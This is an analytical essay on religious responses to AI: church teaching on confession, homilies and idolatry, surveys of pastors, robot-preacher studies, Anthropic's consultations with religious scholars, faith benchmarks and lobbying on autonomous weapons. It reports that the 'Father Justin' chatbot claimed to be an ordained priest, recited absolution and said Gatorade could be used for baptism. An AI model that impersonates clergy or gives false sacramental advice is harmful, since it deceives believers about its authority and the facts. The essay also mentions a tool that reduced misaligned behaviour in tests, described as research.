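The Catholic rule on confession is the clearest. In USA Today's *Confession to a Computer?*, the theologian Thomas Rausch cites canons 965 and 966 of church law, under which only a priest may hear confessions. The canons exclude machines because they aren't priests, and they exclude almost every human being for the same reason, including a nun who has counselled people wisely for forty years. The argument depends entirely on whether someone holds the office, not on how well they would do it. Most Protestants can't use this argument, because they believe that people can confess directly to God.

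Catholic law also reserves the homily, the sermon at Mass, to priests and deacons, but a priest could obey that law and still read out a text that a machine wrote. On 19 February 2026, Pope Leo answered questions from the priests of Rome and invited them to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence", according to the transcript, *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (Leo XIV, 2026). *Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies* (Mancini, 2026) reports that the exchange was private and followed a public speech, so his answer was advice and not a decree.

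Leo gave two reasons. The first is that the brain, like a muscle, needs exercise, which would count equally against copying sermons from a book. The second and more important is that to preach is to share the faith, which AI "will never be able to" do, and parishioners want to see that their priest has known and loved Christ. This reason treats the preacher as a witness, much as a court wants to hear from the person who saw an accident rather than read a better-written account by someone who wasn't there. Better software would not weaken this argument. But it is an argument against letting AI supply the message, and Leo's word "prepare" seems to cover more than that. A priest who asks a chatbot which early Christian writers discussed a passage can still preach from his own faith.

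The Brentwood Statement, which Southern Baptists drafted in April 2026, lets ministers use AI if they verify its output and are open about using it. The Latter-day Saint leader Gerrit Gong asked conference speakers not to use AI for drafts at all. Muslim jurists mostly want it to assist the mufti but not replace him.

Spiritual advice is the least protected role, since no Catholic law reserves it to priests and many laypeople give it. The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* holds that "wisdom of the heart", which lets people connect their decisions with the consequences, "cannot be sought from machines" (no. 114). It also says, quoting the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, that it is unworthy of people to transfer responsibility to a machine (no. 111). Neither passage forbids a Catholic from asking a chatbot how to pray. The more serious objection is that asking might lead to idolatry.

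### The idolatry argument

The drafters of *Antiqua et Nova* make this argument in nos. 104 to 107, near the end of the note. It has roughly these steps:

1. People long for meaning and fulfilment, which only communion with God can truly satisfy.
2. As society drifts away from God, some people are tempted to look for them in AI.
3. To substitute something that people made for God is idolatry, which the Bible forbids.
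4. People made AI. Human minds designed it, it learned from human material, and human labour keeps it running.
5. So people who turn to AI as an "Other" greater than themselves, with which to share existence and responsibilities, risk making it a substitute for God.

*Antiqua et Nova* adds that AI may be more seductive than older idols, because the idols in Psalm 115 have mouths but can't speak, while AI at least seems to. It concludes that people who deified AI would really be worshipping humanity, which would become "enslaved to its own work".

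Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) summarises the note as teaching that the search for artificial intelligence itself risks becoming idolatry. The drafters' claim is narrower. They accept in no. 106 that AI can serve humanity, but warn against giving it "undue worth". An engineer can, for example, train a model to read X-rays without looking to it for fulfilment.

The argument is weakest between steps 2 and 3, because people can look for meaning in something without substituting it for God. They look for meaning in novels and mountains, and few priests would call that idolatry. The argument needs an explanation of when an aid becomes a substitute.

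Reliance and ordinary deference are not enough to count as idolatry, or it would be idolatrous to trust a pilot. But Christians have long used the word for more than believing that a thing is a god, so a critic can't dismiss the charge just because hardly any chatbot users believe that. Paul's letter to the Colossians calls greed idolatry, although a miser doesn't pray to his money. He is an idolater because he gives money the loyalty he owes to God.

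One possible test of whether deference to a machine has become idolatry is whether anything could still overrule the machine. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she has to forgive her brother, who stole from her, and it tells her that she owes him nothing. If she follows this advice but would drop it if her conscience or the Gospel pointed the other way, she is deferring to the chatbot, perhaps unwisely, but not worshipping it. If she stops asking what God wants of her because the chatbot has settled the question, she has given its answer the place that her faith reserves for God. By this test, asking it about practical matters such as plumbing many times a day would not be idolatry, but letting it settle the question about her brother in this way would be, even if she asked only once.

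The test fits the 2026 evangelical statement *Image and Artifact*, which lists finality among the things people owe to God alone. Under this test, little of the argument is specific to machines, since a believer can also treat a guru, a political party or her own pastor as final. Two of the statement's other points add little. The first is that AI is fallible, but an idol would still be an idol if it were infallible. The second is that chatbots learn from human writing, but that doesn't make a chatbot a stand-in for humanity, just as trusting an encyclopaedia doesn't mean worshipping its contributors.

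The part of the argument specific to AI is the claim that a thing that talks is more seductive, which researchers can test. People who don't believe in God have no reason to accept the rest of the argument, though they may share the worry about becoming dependent on something they made.

### A chatbot priest, an AI Jesus and a reference tool

Catholic Answers, a San Diego non-profit that explains and defends the faith, launched a chatbot called "Father Justin" in April 2024. It drew on the organisation's library and appeared on screen as a priest. Jon Sorensen, the chief operating officer, told The Pillar that thousands of people had tested it over six months and that it had cost about $10,000 on top of staff time. His team had first designed a Franciscan friar but switched to a parish priest, partly to avoid seeming to favour one spirituality.

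Within a day, users had found serious faults. The chatbot told The Pillar that it had been a priest for 25 years and belonged to the diocese of Assisi. When the interviewer asked it to hear his confession, it gave him a penance and recited the words of absolution. It also told him that he could baptise a baby with Gatorade in an emergency, which is false because baptism requires water. A writer for The Lamp found that in normal conversation the chatbot said clearly that it could not forgive sins, but other users got the words of absolution by asking for them.

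Catholic Answers quickly dropped the character. Its president, Christopher Check, said that the chatbot was now "just 'Justin'" and could not be laicised "because he never was a real priest" (America Magazine, 2024). At the launch, the IT director had explained that the priest conveyed an "authoritative yet approachable" manner, and had been confident that nobody would mistake the software for a human being. He was probably right, but the main danger was that a user could know he was talking to software and still think that its absolution counted, because a Catholic organisation had dressed it as a priest.

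Removing the collar dealt with this problem but not with the advice on Gatorade, an ordinary factual error that better software or closer checking could prevent.

Also in 2024, a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an AI Jesus on a screen in a confessional, where visitors could talk to it. Rausch told USA Today that this was in no way equivalent to the sacrament, and described AI as an "impersonal set of technologies". An AI Jesus implies even more authority than an AI priest, because Catholics believe that forgiveness comes from Christ and that a priest only grants it on his behalf.

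A third system, Magisterium AI, answers questions about Catholic teaching without pretending to be anyone. USCCB's *Catholic chat bot* covers a forum in Rome on how such tools could help the church to evangelise. The lack of a persona avoids the confusion over sacraments, but users could easily take Magisterium AI's answers for official ones, because "Magisterium" is the Catholic word for the church's teaching authority.

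### What pastors and churchgoers do

Lifeway Research, part of the Southern Baptist publisher Lifeway, surveyed American Protestants in September 2025 and published the results the following April. For *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it telephoned 1,003 senior pastors, drawn at random from a list of all Protestant churches. Ten per cent said they regularly used AI for ministry and 32 per cent were experimenting with it. Another 18 per cent were waiting for better examples, 18 per cent were deliberately avoiding it and 20 per cent were ignoring it.

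Most of the pastors also chose concerns about quality from a list: 84 per cent agreed that people must assume AI content contains errors and edit it accordingly, 81 per cent found it hard to ensure reliable sources, and 76 per cent mentioned bias. Only 55 per cent chose "God has always shared his Word through people, and AI isn't a person", though 66 per cent of Baptists did. More of these pastors therefore doubt AI's ability than object to it because it isn't a person. If the software keeps improving, many of them may lose their main reasons for caution.

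Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,200 people who attend services at least monthly. Forty-four per cent saw nothing wrong with their pastor using AI "to help in sermon preparation" and 43 per cent disagreed, a difference within the 3.2-point margin of error. More respondents strongly disagreed (24 per cent) than strongly agreed (16 per cent). Men were more likely than women to see nothing wrong with the practice (53 against 37 per cent). "Help" could mean anything from checking a date to writing the whole sermon. Sixty-one per cent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity.

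The polling firm Barna found more trust and more worry. Its report *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) draws on online surveys of 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December.

| | Practising Christians | Pastors |
|---|---|---|
| Would trust AI's advice on growing spiritually | 48% | 12% |
| Would trust AI's advice on meaning or purpose | 54% | 6% |
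| Worry about AI misinterpreting scripture | 83% | 94% |
| Worry about AI acting as a replacement for God | 65% | 79% |
| Worry about AI replacing pastors or spiritual leaders | 72% | 63% |

If 48 per cent would trust AI with their spiritual growth and 83 per cent fear that it will misread scripture, at least 31 per cent must hold both views. These views can be consistent. Someone can use a chatbot to plan her Bible reading and still worry about what it will tell her teenage son. She may also trust it only "somewhat", which Barna counts as trust, and check what it tells her.

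Another of Barna's questions comes closer to measuring authority. Thirty-four per cent of practising Christians agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, and 60 per cent disagreed. Those who agreed don't necessarily defer to AI, because some may have a low opinion of pastors' advice. Barna produced the research with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and has an interest in the subject.

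Barna and Lifeway differ widely on how many pastors use AI. In a separate report, Barna found that 13 per cent of pastors never use it, compared with 56 per cent in Lifeway's survey. Lifeway asked pastors to choose one description of their use "for ministry", while Barna counted use for tasks such as graphic design (37 per cent) and brainstorming (50 per cent). Pastors who answer online surveys may also be keener on technology than those who answer telephone surveys. Lifeway's random sample probably gives a better estimate of how many pastors use AI, though Barna's list is more useful for learning what they do with it.

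Barna also reports that 24 per cent of pastors write or edit sermons with AI. It says this has nearly doubled since 2024, but the earlier figure, 12 per cent, was the share who felt comfortable using AI to write sermons, so the two aren't directly comparable. Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025) quotes a Lutheran pastor, Naomi Sease Carriker, who compares a sermon to "a mini research paper" due every week. AI can obviously help with a sermon of that kind, but it can help much less if a sermon is testimony, as Leo thinks.

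These figures don't show that believers ignore official teaching. Barna and Lifeway collected their data between September and December 2025, before Leo spoke to the priests of Rome and before the Brentwood Statement. Both surveyed Protestant pastors, who don't answer to the pope. A pastor who edits a sermon with AI and checks the result also doesn't break the Brentwood Statement's rules. The clearest gap is between laypeople and their own clergy, since practising Christians are four times as likely as pastors to trust AI with spiritual growth.

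### The robot preacher experiments

Before chatbots were common, Jackson, Yam and colleagues tested how people respond to robot preachers (*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, 2023). Their first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar had preached since 2019. They surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher, gave each 1,000 yen (about eight dollars), and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Sixty-eight per cent of those who heard the robot donated, compared with 80 per cent of those who heard a human.

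The researchers did not assign visitors to preachers at random, and the sermons differed. Only 39 per cent of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62 per cent of the human preacher's. The difference in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for this and other beliefs, but the two audiences may have differed in unmeasured ways.

The second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, was better controlled. Each of 239 visitors heard the same sermon from either a robot or a human, and could then donate part of a five-dollar payment. Those who heard the robot gave less, were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple, and were slightly less inclined to pass on the message. Jackson and colleagues randomised days, not individual visitors, and had only two weeks at the temple, so a few unusual days could have influenced the result.

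In the third study, 274 American Christians read the same sermon online. Some believed a preacher had written it, and others believed an AI program had. On a ten-point scale, they rated how committed they would feel if they heard it in their own church. The average was 6.41 in the preacher group and 5.41 in the AI group.

Jackson and colleagues attribute these results to credibility. They argue that people learn beliefs from those who make sacrifices for them, as a celibate priest or a fasting monk does, and a robot gives nothing up. Their statistical models fit this explanation, which is close to Leo's remark that parishioners want to see their priest's faith. But their credibility scale is partly based on whether the preacher believes the sermon, and a robot could hardly score well on that. The donations are more informative than the ratings, but they only measure small gifts on the day,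 so the studies don't show that anyone's faith declined.

The machines in these studies are also out of date. Mindar repeats one fixed sermon, and the online study predates ChatGPT. Later evidence on AI-led worship is thin. *AI in the House of God* (Perera and Athukorala, 2025) examined YouTube comments on AI-led services in Germany and Texas and found strong opposition, including fears that people would worship AI. But people who comment on such videos are unlikely to be typical believers.

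*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two American samples totalling 695 people, those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. This seems to be mainly because religious people ask everyone for moral advice more often, including friends and family, and to a lesser extent because they were more inclined to see chatbots as moral authorities.

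Zheng and colleagues also tested whether religious people turn to chatbots because they see them as humanlike. Religious people did see chatbots as slightly more humanlike, but this no longer explained their advice-seeking once the researchers considered all the explanations together. That counts somewhat against the Vatican's picture of AI as a seductive "Other", and suggests that most of these people treat a chatbot as one more adviser. The evidence is limited because each survey was taken at a single point in time. People also reported their prayer, their other advice-seeking and their chatbot use on the same frequency scale, so those who tend to choose high numbers would strengthen the correlation.

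The two sets of findings are compatible. Jackson and colleagues studied machines that preach, while Zheng and colleagues studied people asking for advice in private. A believer may want a preacher who lives by the message and not care whether an adviser does.

### Is a chatbot different from a book?

Sorensen defended Father Justin by pointing out that most people already find Catholic Answers' material through internet searches. Its website gets more than two million visits a month, while its apologists answer about eight questions a day on the radio. Sorensen would prefer personal contact, but the organisation can't afford enough staff. Michael Baggot, a priest and bioethicist who spoke at the forum in Rome, looked online for answers to his own questions about the faith before he became a Catholic. If the church doesn't object to that, it is hard to see why it should object to a chatbot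 that gives the same answers.

Preaching someone else's words also has precedents. In the sixteenth century the Church of England published two Books of Homilies, and clergy without a licence to preach had to read them aloud. Those priests were not sharing their own experience of Christ either. Leo could reply that people who held the faith wrote the homilies and that a church approved them. A priest who reads out a chatbot's sermon has neither assurance unless he checks every line himself.

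A chatbot also composes a new answer for each person, which nobody has reviewed. An editor at Catholic Answers can correct a bad article for every later reader, and Sorensen said his staff do this regularly. Probably none of his apologists ever wrote, as the chatbot did, that Gatorade was suitable for baptism. A chatbot makes deference easier because it usually gives one answer, whereas a search engine returns several pages by different writers and the user has to choose between them.

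A chatbot can be more helpful than a book on forgiveness because it can respond to a person's situation. If a woman's brother has stolen from her, it can ask her what happened and suggest that she speak to her pastor. The comparison with books is therefore a good defence of using AI to find out what a church teaches, provided that people can check the answer. It doesn't justify accepting absolution from a machine, because a Catholic who reads the words of absolution in a book doesn't think the book has forgiven him.

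## Does religious involvement make AI systems more trustworthy?

Far more people take advice from general-purpose chatbots than from an AI Jesus. Religious bodies don't control how those chatbots answer, but some of the companies that make them now ask religious thinkers how the systems should behave. These consultations would make a system more trustworthy if they led to better advice or less harm, but not if they only made it mention religion more often or made believers like it more.

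### Who has met whom

Anthropic has involved religious figures more than other AI companies have, at least in public. It shapes its chatbot, Claude, with written principles it calls a constitution. Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest in Silicon Valley, contributed to drafting it, according to Brussels Signal (2026). Later, on 30 and 31 March 2026, fifteen Christian scholars met Anthropic staff at the company's San Francisco headquarters, according to one scholar's account for AI and Faith. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that the aim was to help refine the constitution.

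An anonymous participant said in Business Report (2026) that the scholars spent most of their time with researchers who study how Claude works internally. Some staff did not want to rule out that they were creating something they owed moral duties to, while others found the idea unhelpful. Santa Clara ethicist Brian Green told Scientific American that everyone was eager to listen, but that there was also a question of "what do we do with this information".

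A late April meeting included Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Latter-day Saints and Greek Orthodox Christians. At about the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives to a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York organised by a Geneva-based interfaith alliance. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion in a quest to create ethical AI* (2026) reports that the organisers want companies eventually to follow a set of norms informed by many faiths. The organisers plan further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi.

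The Vatican's older contacts with the industry include the Minerva Dialogues, a regular private gathering where church officials and theologians talk with scientists and technology executives. In a 2023 address to the group, Pope Francis advised caution about delegating judgements to algorithms, advice that *Antiqua et Nova* quotes in no. 94. The Dialogues therefore influenced church teaching, but because they are private, any effect on products is hard to trace.

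Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes an experiment that came out of the company's consultations, which have included more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call the tool just before consequential actions, often noting its own conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests.

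This is the best evidence so far that the consultations can change how a system behaves, but it is weak evidence about religion. Anthropic gave no figures and doesn't yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder rather than from pausing to reflect. The idea may also owe more to psychology than to faith. Researchers could test these possibilities by comparing reminders from a religious tradition with secular ones and with a blank message that only makes Claude pause.

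### What Olah asked of the church

At the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Anthropic's Christopher Olah gave a different reason for involving religious bodies. He said that every leading AI company, including his own, faces commercial and geopolitical pressures, as well as pride and ambition, that can conflict with doing the right thing (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*, 2026). He therefore wanted "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend" to criticize the companies from outside.

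Olah thought the church's voice was most needed on two questions besides the nature of AI models. One was how to share AI's gains with poor countries if machines displace labour on a very large scale. He said no mechanism exists for this. The other was what it would mean for people and families to flourish alongside AI, which he said a lab could not answer.

He argued that religious bodies are valuable for their independence as well as their wisdom. But he also hoped for "a long collaboration", and a critic who visits regularly and sees her suggestions adopted may find it harder to stay independent.

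### Who chooses the values

Pope Leo wants developers to put values into machines but doesn't think this is enough. In no. 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he forbids entrusting lethal decisions to machines, but at the end he still favours instilling moral values in them. He discusses developers' responsibility for what they make in no. 111, and in no. 107 he says that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the morality.

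Suppose a military supplier trains its software never to propose a hospital as a target. Under no. 198, this is worth doing, but an officer must still decide on each attack, because good values give the software no right to kill. Under no. 111, the engineers can't leave the ethics of their product to others. Under no. 107, it also matters who decided to protect hospitals but not, for example, power stations, and whether the people who depend on the power had any say. For Leo, then, better values make a machine safer to use but don't give anyone a reason to defer to it on such decisions.

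Consultation only partly answers the objection in no. 107. Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, so anyone can criticise it, and the company now hears from more people before revising it. But it still chooses whom to consult and which advice to take. Green, for example, was invited through a friend of a friend. Religious advisers would have more influence if they could block a change, or if the company had to publish the advice it rejected. But a dozen theologians with a veto would still be a small group deciding morality for everyone else.

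### The AllFaith Benchmark

Religious universities have also begun testing AI systems from the outside. The Consortium for the Evaluation of Faith and Ethics in AI includes researchers from Baylor (Baptist), Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish), and hopes to influence how companies develop their models, according to Deseret News (2026). Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) present the consortium's AllFaith Benchmark in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, where "omissive bias" means a system's failure to raise a relevant perspective.

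Researchers tested whether models bring up religion when someone asks an everyday ethical question that doesn't mention it, such as how to practise forgiveness. They gathered 343 questions, 205 from real conversations with ChatGPT and the rest from religious sources and researchers, and put 150 of them to 27 models. One of those models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the answers from 0 (no religion) to 4 (mostly religious), and any score above 0 counted as a mention. On average, the models mentioned religion in about 8 per cent of answers, or 13 out of 150.

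In a comparison survey, 1,125 American adults each read ten of the 343 questions and rated whether an answer would refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The ratings averaged about 3, or "maybe", and even non-religious respondents gave moderate scores.

The 8 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often models mention religion in general, because Wingate and colleagues kept the 150 questions on which people's expectations and the models' behaviour differed most. They had also set their sorting software to keep only those questions from ChatGPT conversations where a strong answer "would likely be incomplete" without religion or spirituality. The result for all 343 questions is more informative. Expectations and behaviour correlated only weakly (0.26), which suggests that the models are poor at identifying when people expect religion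 to come up.

However, the survey didn't ask about AI. It described the questions as ones that might arise "in conversation between two ordinary people", and someone may expect a friend to mention prayer without wanting a chatbot to do so. In *Do AI Models Omit Religion?*, a Church News article, Walker (2026) reports that most people expect religious perspectives in responses to ethical questions, but the survey's average answer of "maybe" doesn't support a claim that strong.

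Some of the scoring is also doubtful. The researchers present one sample answer as having no religious content, though it suggests that a user who regrets past mistakes talk to a "spiritual advisor". They fault another, which gives the age of the universe as 13.8 billion years, for leaving out creation narratives. They also contradict themselves about grief, listing it in one place among the topics where religion comes up least in models' answers and in another among those where it comes up more.

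The benchmark rewards any mention of religion, however shallow, so a company could get a perfect score by ending every answer with a suggestion to pray, without making its advice any better. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that the researchers consider calibration the better target, meaning that a model should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. The benchmark doesn't measure calibration.

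The sponsors have an interest in the results. Ten of the sixteen authors work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Latter-day Saint church, and one is from the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which helped fund the project. The apostle Gerrit Gong announced the consortium and introduced its research in Athens. Of the 41 benchmark questions that did not come from ChatGPT conversations, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials and none from Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist ones. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the paper names its funders, publishes its prompts and acknowledges several of these limits. But a consortium with Muslim and secular members would probably have chosen different questions.

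Gloo, a church technology company, has a separate benchmark that measures theological substance. Deseret News (2026) reports that models scored an average of 48 out of 100 on faith and that models called God a "higher power" and prayer "mindfulness". A Christian may well find such answers thin, though they may suit a user who hasn't said what she believes.

### Advice on changing religion

The consortium's second test examined whether models treat users of different faiths consistently, which is closer to trustworthiness. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell each of 20 models that he had belonged to one faith all his life and now felt drawn to another. They used 14 categories, including atheism and agnosticism, which gives 182 possible changes (14 × 13). GPT 5.4 scored every reply from 1 (strongly discourages the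 change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people also scored a sample of 28 replies, and GPT 5.4's scores were within a point of their consensus in 88 per cent of comparisons.

For each category, the researchers took the average score for joining, *J*, and subtracted the average score for leaving, *L*:

*Δ* = *J* − *L*.

If models scored 5 when users wanted to join a faith and 4 when users wanted to leave it (invented figures), *Δ* would be 1 and the faith would count as favoured. On average, the models most favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, and least favoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism.

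This measure can mislead. Christianity Daily, reporting the consortium's results for 14 models, gives the share of cases in which models encouraged people to join each group. Agnosticism had the highest share, at 70 per cent, followed by the Bahá'í faith (63) and Catholicism (61). The share was 33 per cent for evangelical Protestantism, 32 for Sunni Islam and about 3 for Jehovah's Witnesses. Agnosticism still has a low *Δ* because models also readily encourage people to leave it.

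Averages also hide large differences between models. Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes of faith, whereas the others tended to encourage them. Grok 4.20 was the least even-handed. Among six models that Israelsen and colleagues examined closely, four disfavoured Buddhism and two favoured it. The researchers suspect that much of this variation comes from the companies' later training, since raw training data alone seems unlikely to explain it. Someone thinking of leaving their church may therefore be encouraged or discouraged depending on which app they use.

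The researchers acknowledge that unequal treatment isn't always unfair. Some religions don't seek converts, and some require much more of their members. A good friend might remind someone about to become a Jehovah's Witness that members refuse blood transfusions, but would have no similar warning for a future agnostic. The judge that produced the scores was also one of the tested models, and its instructions described the task as detecting bias. The study is good evidence that models are inconsistent with one another, but weaker evidence that any one of them is prejudiced.

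### The case for religious input

The best argument for consulting religious thinkers is that, as Green points out, religions have worked on moral formation for thousands of years. Developers can't write a rule for every situation, so Anthropic tries to give Claude a character that will hold up in new ones. Someone who trains novices in a monastery has probably learned something about how people come to behave well when nobody is watching, and developers want their models to do the same. A language model has no body, childhood or community, so an idea that works on novices may fail on it, but developers can test each idea separately.

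Religious reviewers can also catch errors. A chatbot that advises a bereaved Muslim family should know that burial normally takes place as soon as possible, and an imam would notice at once if it got this wrong. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Faith in Anthropic* (2026), written after a gathering at Anthropic, David Zvi Kalman, a scholar of Jewish thought, argues more broadly that a company that wants to learn from human wisdom has to engage with religious wisdom too.

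### Which traditions count

The anthropologist Webb Keane objects that companies tend to treat religion as a rule book from which to extract moral principles. In ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), he argues that this approach suits scriptural religions, in practice mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. It would distort traditions that don't see themselves mainly as systems of ethics, and neglect the ritual and relationships through which people live their faith.

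Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. This is hard when religions contradict each other. If a divorced woman asks whether she may remarry, Catholic teaching generally requires an annulment first, while Jewish law requires a religious bill of divorce. Averaging these answers would not help her. Weighting by population would also leave Sikhs and Bahá'ís with almost no influence.

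Anthropic replies that it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition and is asking how good character forms, not which religion is right. That distinction helps, but a Jesuit and a Zen teacher may disagree about what good character is as well as how to form it. Leaving religion out would not be neutral either, because developers have to train some values into a model, and Wingate and colleagues argue that secularism is one position among others. Keane's objection therefore seems to apply more to consulting a narrow group and using a crude method than to consultation itself. Anthropic had widened the group by late April, though ABC News notes that it doesn't list the traditions it has consulted.

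### Borrowed legitimacy and borrowed authority

Critics also suspect that the companies want to improve their reputations by associating with religion, a suspicion critics also had when companies signed the Rome Call. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the effort is "at best" a distraction. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute fears that people who discuss how to make AI ethical assume that companies should build it at all.

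Green denies that Anthropic's meetings were ethics-washing. He thinks the company is sincere, and that religious thinkers would quickly notice if it weren't. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, was also impressed by how rigorously the staff engaged with religion. Both attended the meetings, unlike their critics, so their impressions deserve some weight. But Olah himself said that sincere people bend to incentives, so sincerity is a poor guarantee of good conduct. The Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz suggests judging companies by what they do, whatever their intentions. By that standard, the reminder tool counts for more than any number of meetings, and would count for still more if Anthropic published the results.

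Another danger is that believers will defer to a machine because religious people helped to shape it. In *Are you there, AI?* (University of Michigan, 2023), Keane warned about giving moral authority to "godbots", chatbots that answer from religious texts. A general chatbot with a priest among its advisers could gain some of that authority without anyone intending it. Suppose a Catholic asks Claude whether her first marriage was valid. Her church reserves that judgement for its tribunals, but if she knows a priest worked on Claude's constitution, she may assume the answer has the church's approval.

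Defenders can reply that religious input could equally reduce deference, because advisers can ask developers to make models recognise such questions and refer people to the right authority. Wingate and colleagues similarly propose that models suggest support from clergy or a religious community. A referral would help the woman if the model explained what a tribunal does and left the verdict to it. If the model gave a confident verdict first, the referral would probably come too late, because she would already have her answer.

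## What religious bodies have asked of governments, and with what effect

Religious bodies have also taken their demands to legislatures, courts and the United Nations, because AI companies can ignore their religious advisers but not the law. Some of what they asked for has happened, but it is much harder to show that their requests caused it.

### How influence could be shown

Suppose a bishops' conference writes to a senator in March, asking her to protect a rule that a person must review every refused benefit claim. In July she votes to protect it. The letter can have influenced her vote only if it reached her before she made up her mind, which may have been long before July. A public mention of the letter would be some evidence that it did, but a mention in her staff's private notes would be stronger, since politicians also quote religious leaders to dignify decisions they have made for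 other reasons. If doctors, trade unions and her state's attorney general had all asked for the same thing, she would probably have voted the same way without the bishops. The best evidence of religious influence would be a decision that religious bodies wanted and hardly anyone else did.

Shared vocabulary is weak evidence that religious bodies influenced government policy. Richardson notes that Executive Order 14179, which sets out the Trump administration's aims for AI, uses the phrase "human flourishing", and she thinks the order's focus matches that of religious leaders. The White House used the phrase again in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to Catholic News Agency's *White House releases U.S. plan for AI*. But Trump signed the order in January 2025, months before evangelical leaders and Catholic bishops sent the letters on AI discussed below, so those letters can't be the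 reason the phrase appears in the order.

This test will miss some real effects. A church that raises a subject every year may stop governments from dropping it, and a politician may find it easier to oppose an industry when the pastors in his state agree with him. But such effects leave little evidence, and the people who report them often did the lobbying themselves.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

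The Holy See is a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, and so takes part in its decisions. It spoke against autonomous weapons at a meeting of the treaty's member states in Geneva on 14 November 2013. The next day, the states agreed to hold their first expert talks on the subject.

The order of events is consistent with religious influence, but the states had other reasons to act. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had begun work that April, and in May the UN investigator Christof Heyns had asked governments to adopt moratoriums. Pakistan called for a ban the same month, before the Holy See had spoken, and Cuba, Ecuador and Egypt did so in 2014. Pakistan and Egypt are mostly Muslim, and none of the four countries was a leader in the technology, so they had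 little to lose from a ban.

Pope Francis took the same demand to the leaders of the G7 in June 2024, an audience that almost no other campaigner could get. Richardson quotes him as urging them to reconsider such weapons and "ultimately ban their use". The leaders did not adopt his demand, and in their communiqué they called instead for a framework for the responsible military use of AI.

In June 2026 the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches, joined some 200 other organisations in signing a statement that called on states and technology companies to stop using AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. According to Ecumenical News' *World churches body signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*, this includes software that only supports decisions or suggests targets. Francis had objected to delegating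 the choice of whom to kill to machines. The 2026 statement would also stop officers from relying on such software even if they check every suggestion.

The signatories reject the claim that AI makes war more precise or humane, and want anyone who deploys systems used to commit international crimes to be held criminally responsible. They also argue that AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said this in almost the same words in February. If the drafters took the point from him, a company influenced a religious body's position.

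The Council announced its signature on 15 June, as the UN began three days of informal exchanges on military AI. These exchanges do not produce binding decisions, so there was no vote that the statement could have influenced.

Formal progress has been slow. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that opened further consultations on autonomous weapons. The expert group in Geneva had until the convention's 2026 review conference to settle the elements of an agreement, but it works by consensus, so a few military powers can hold it up. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force. Religious bodies agree with a large majority of states, so their own contribution is hard to see. The governments they most need to persuade are the ones developing the weapons. If one of those governments changed its position and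 cited the Holy See's arguments as a reason, that would be a good sign of influence.

### The theologians' brief for Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave American Catholics a chance to make the argument in court. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, declared it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems.

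Fourteen scholars, signing as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), then filed a friend-of-the-court brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown* dates their announcement to 13 March, and the copy filed with the federal appeals court in Washington is dated 16 March. They wrote as individuals and did not claim to speak for the church.

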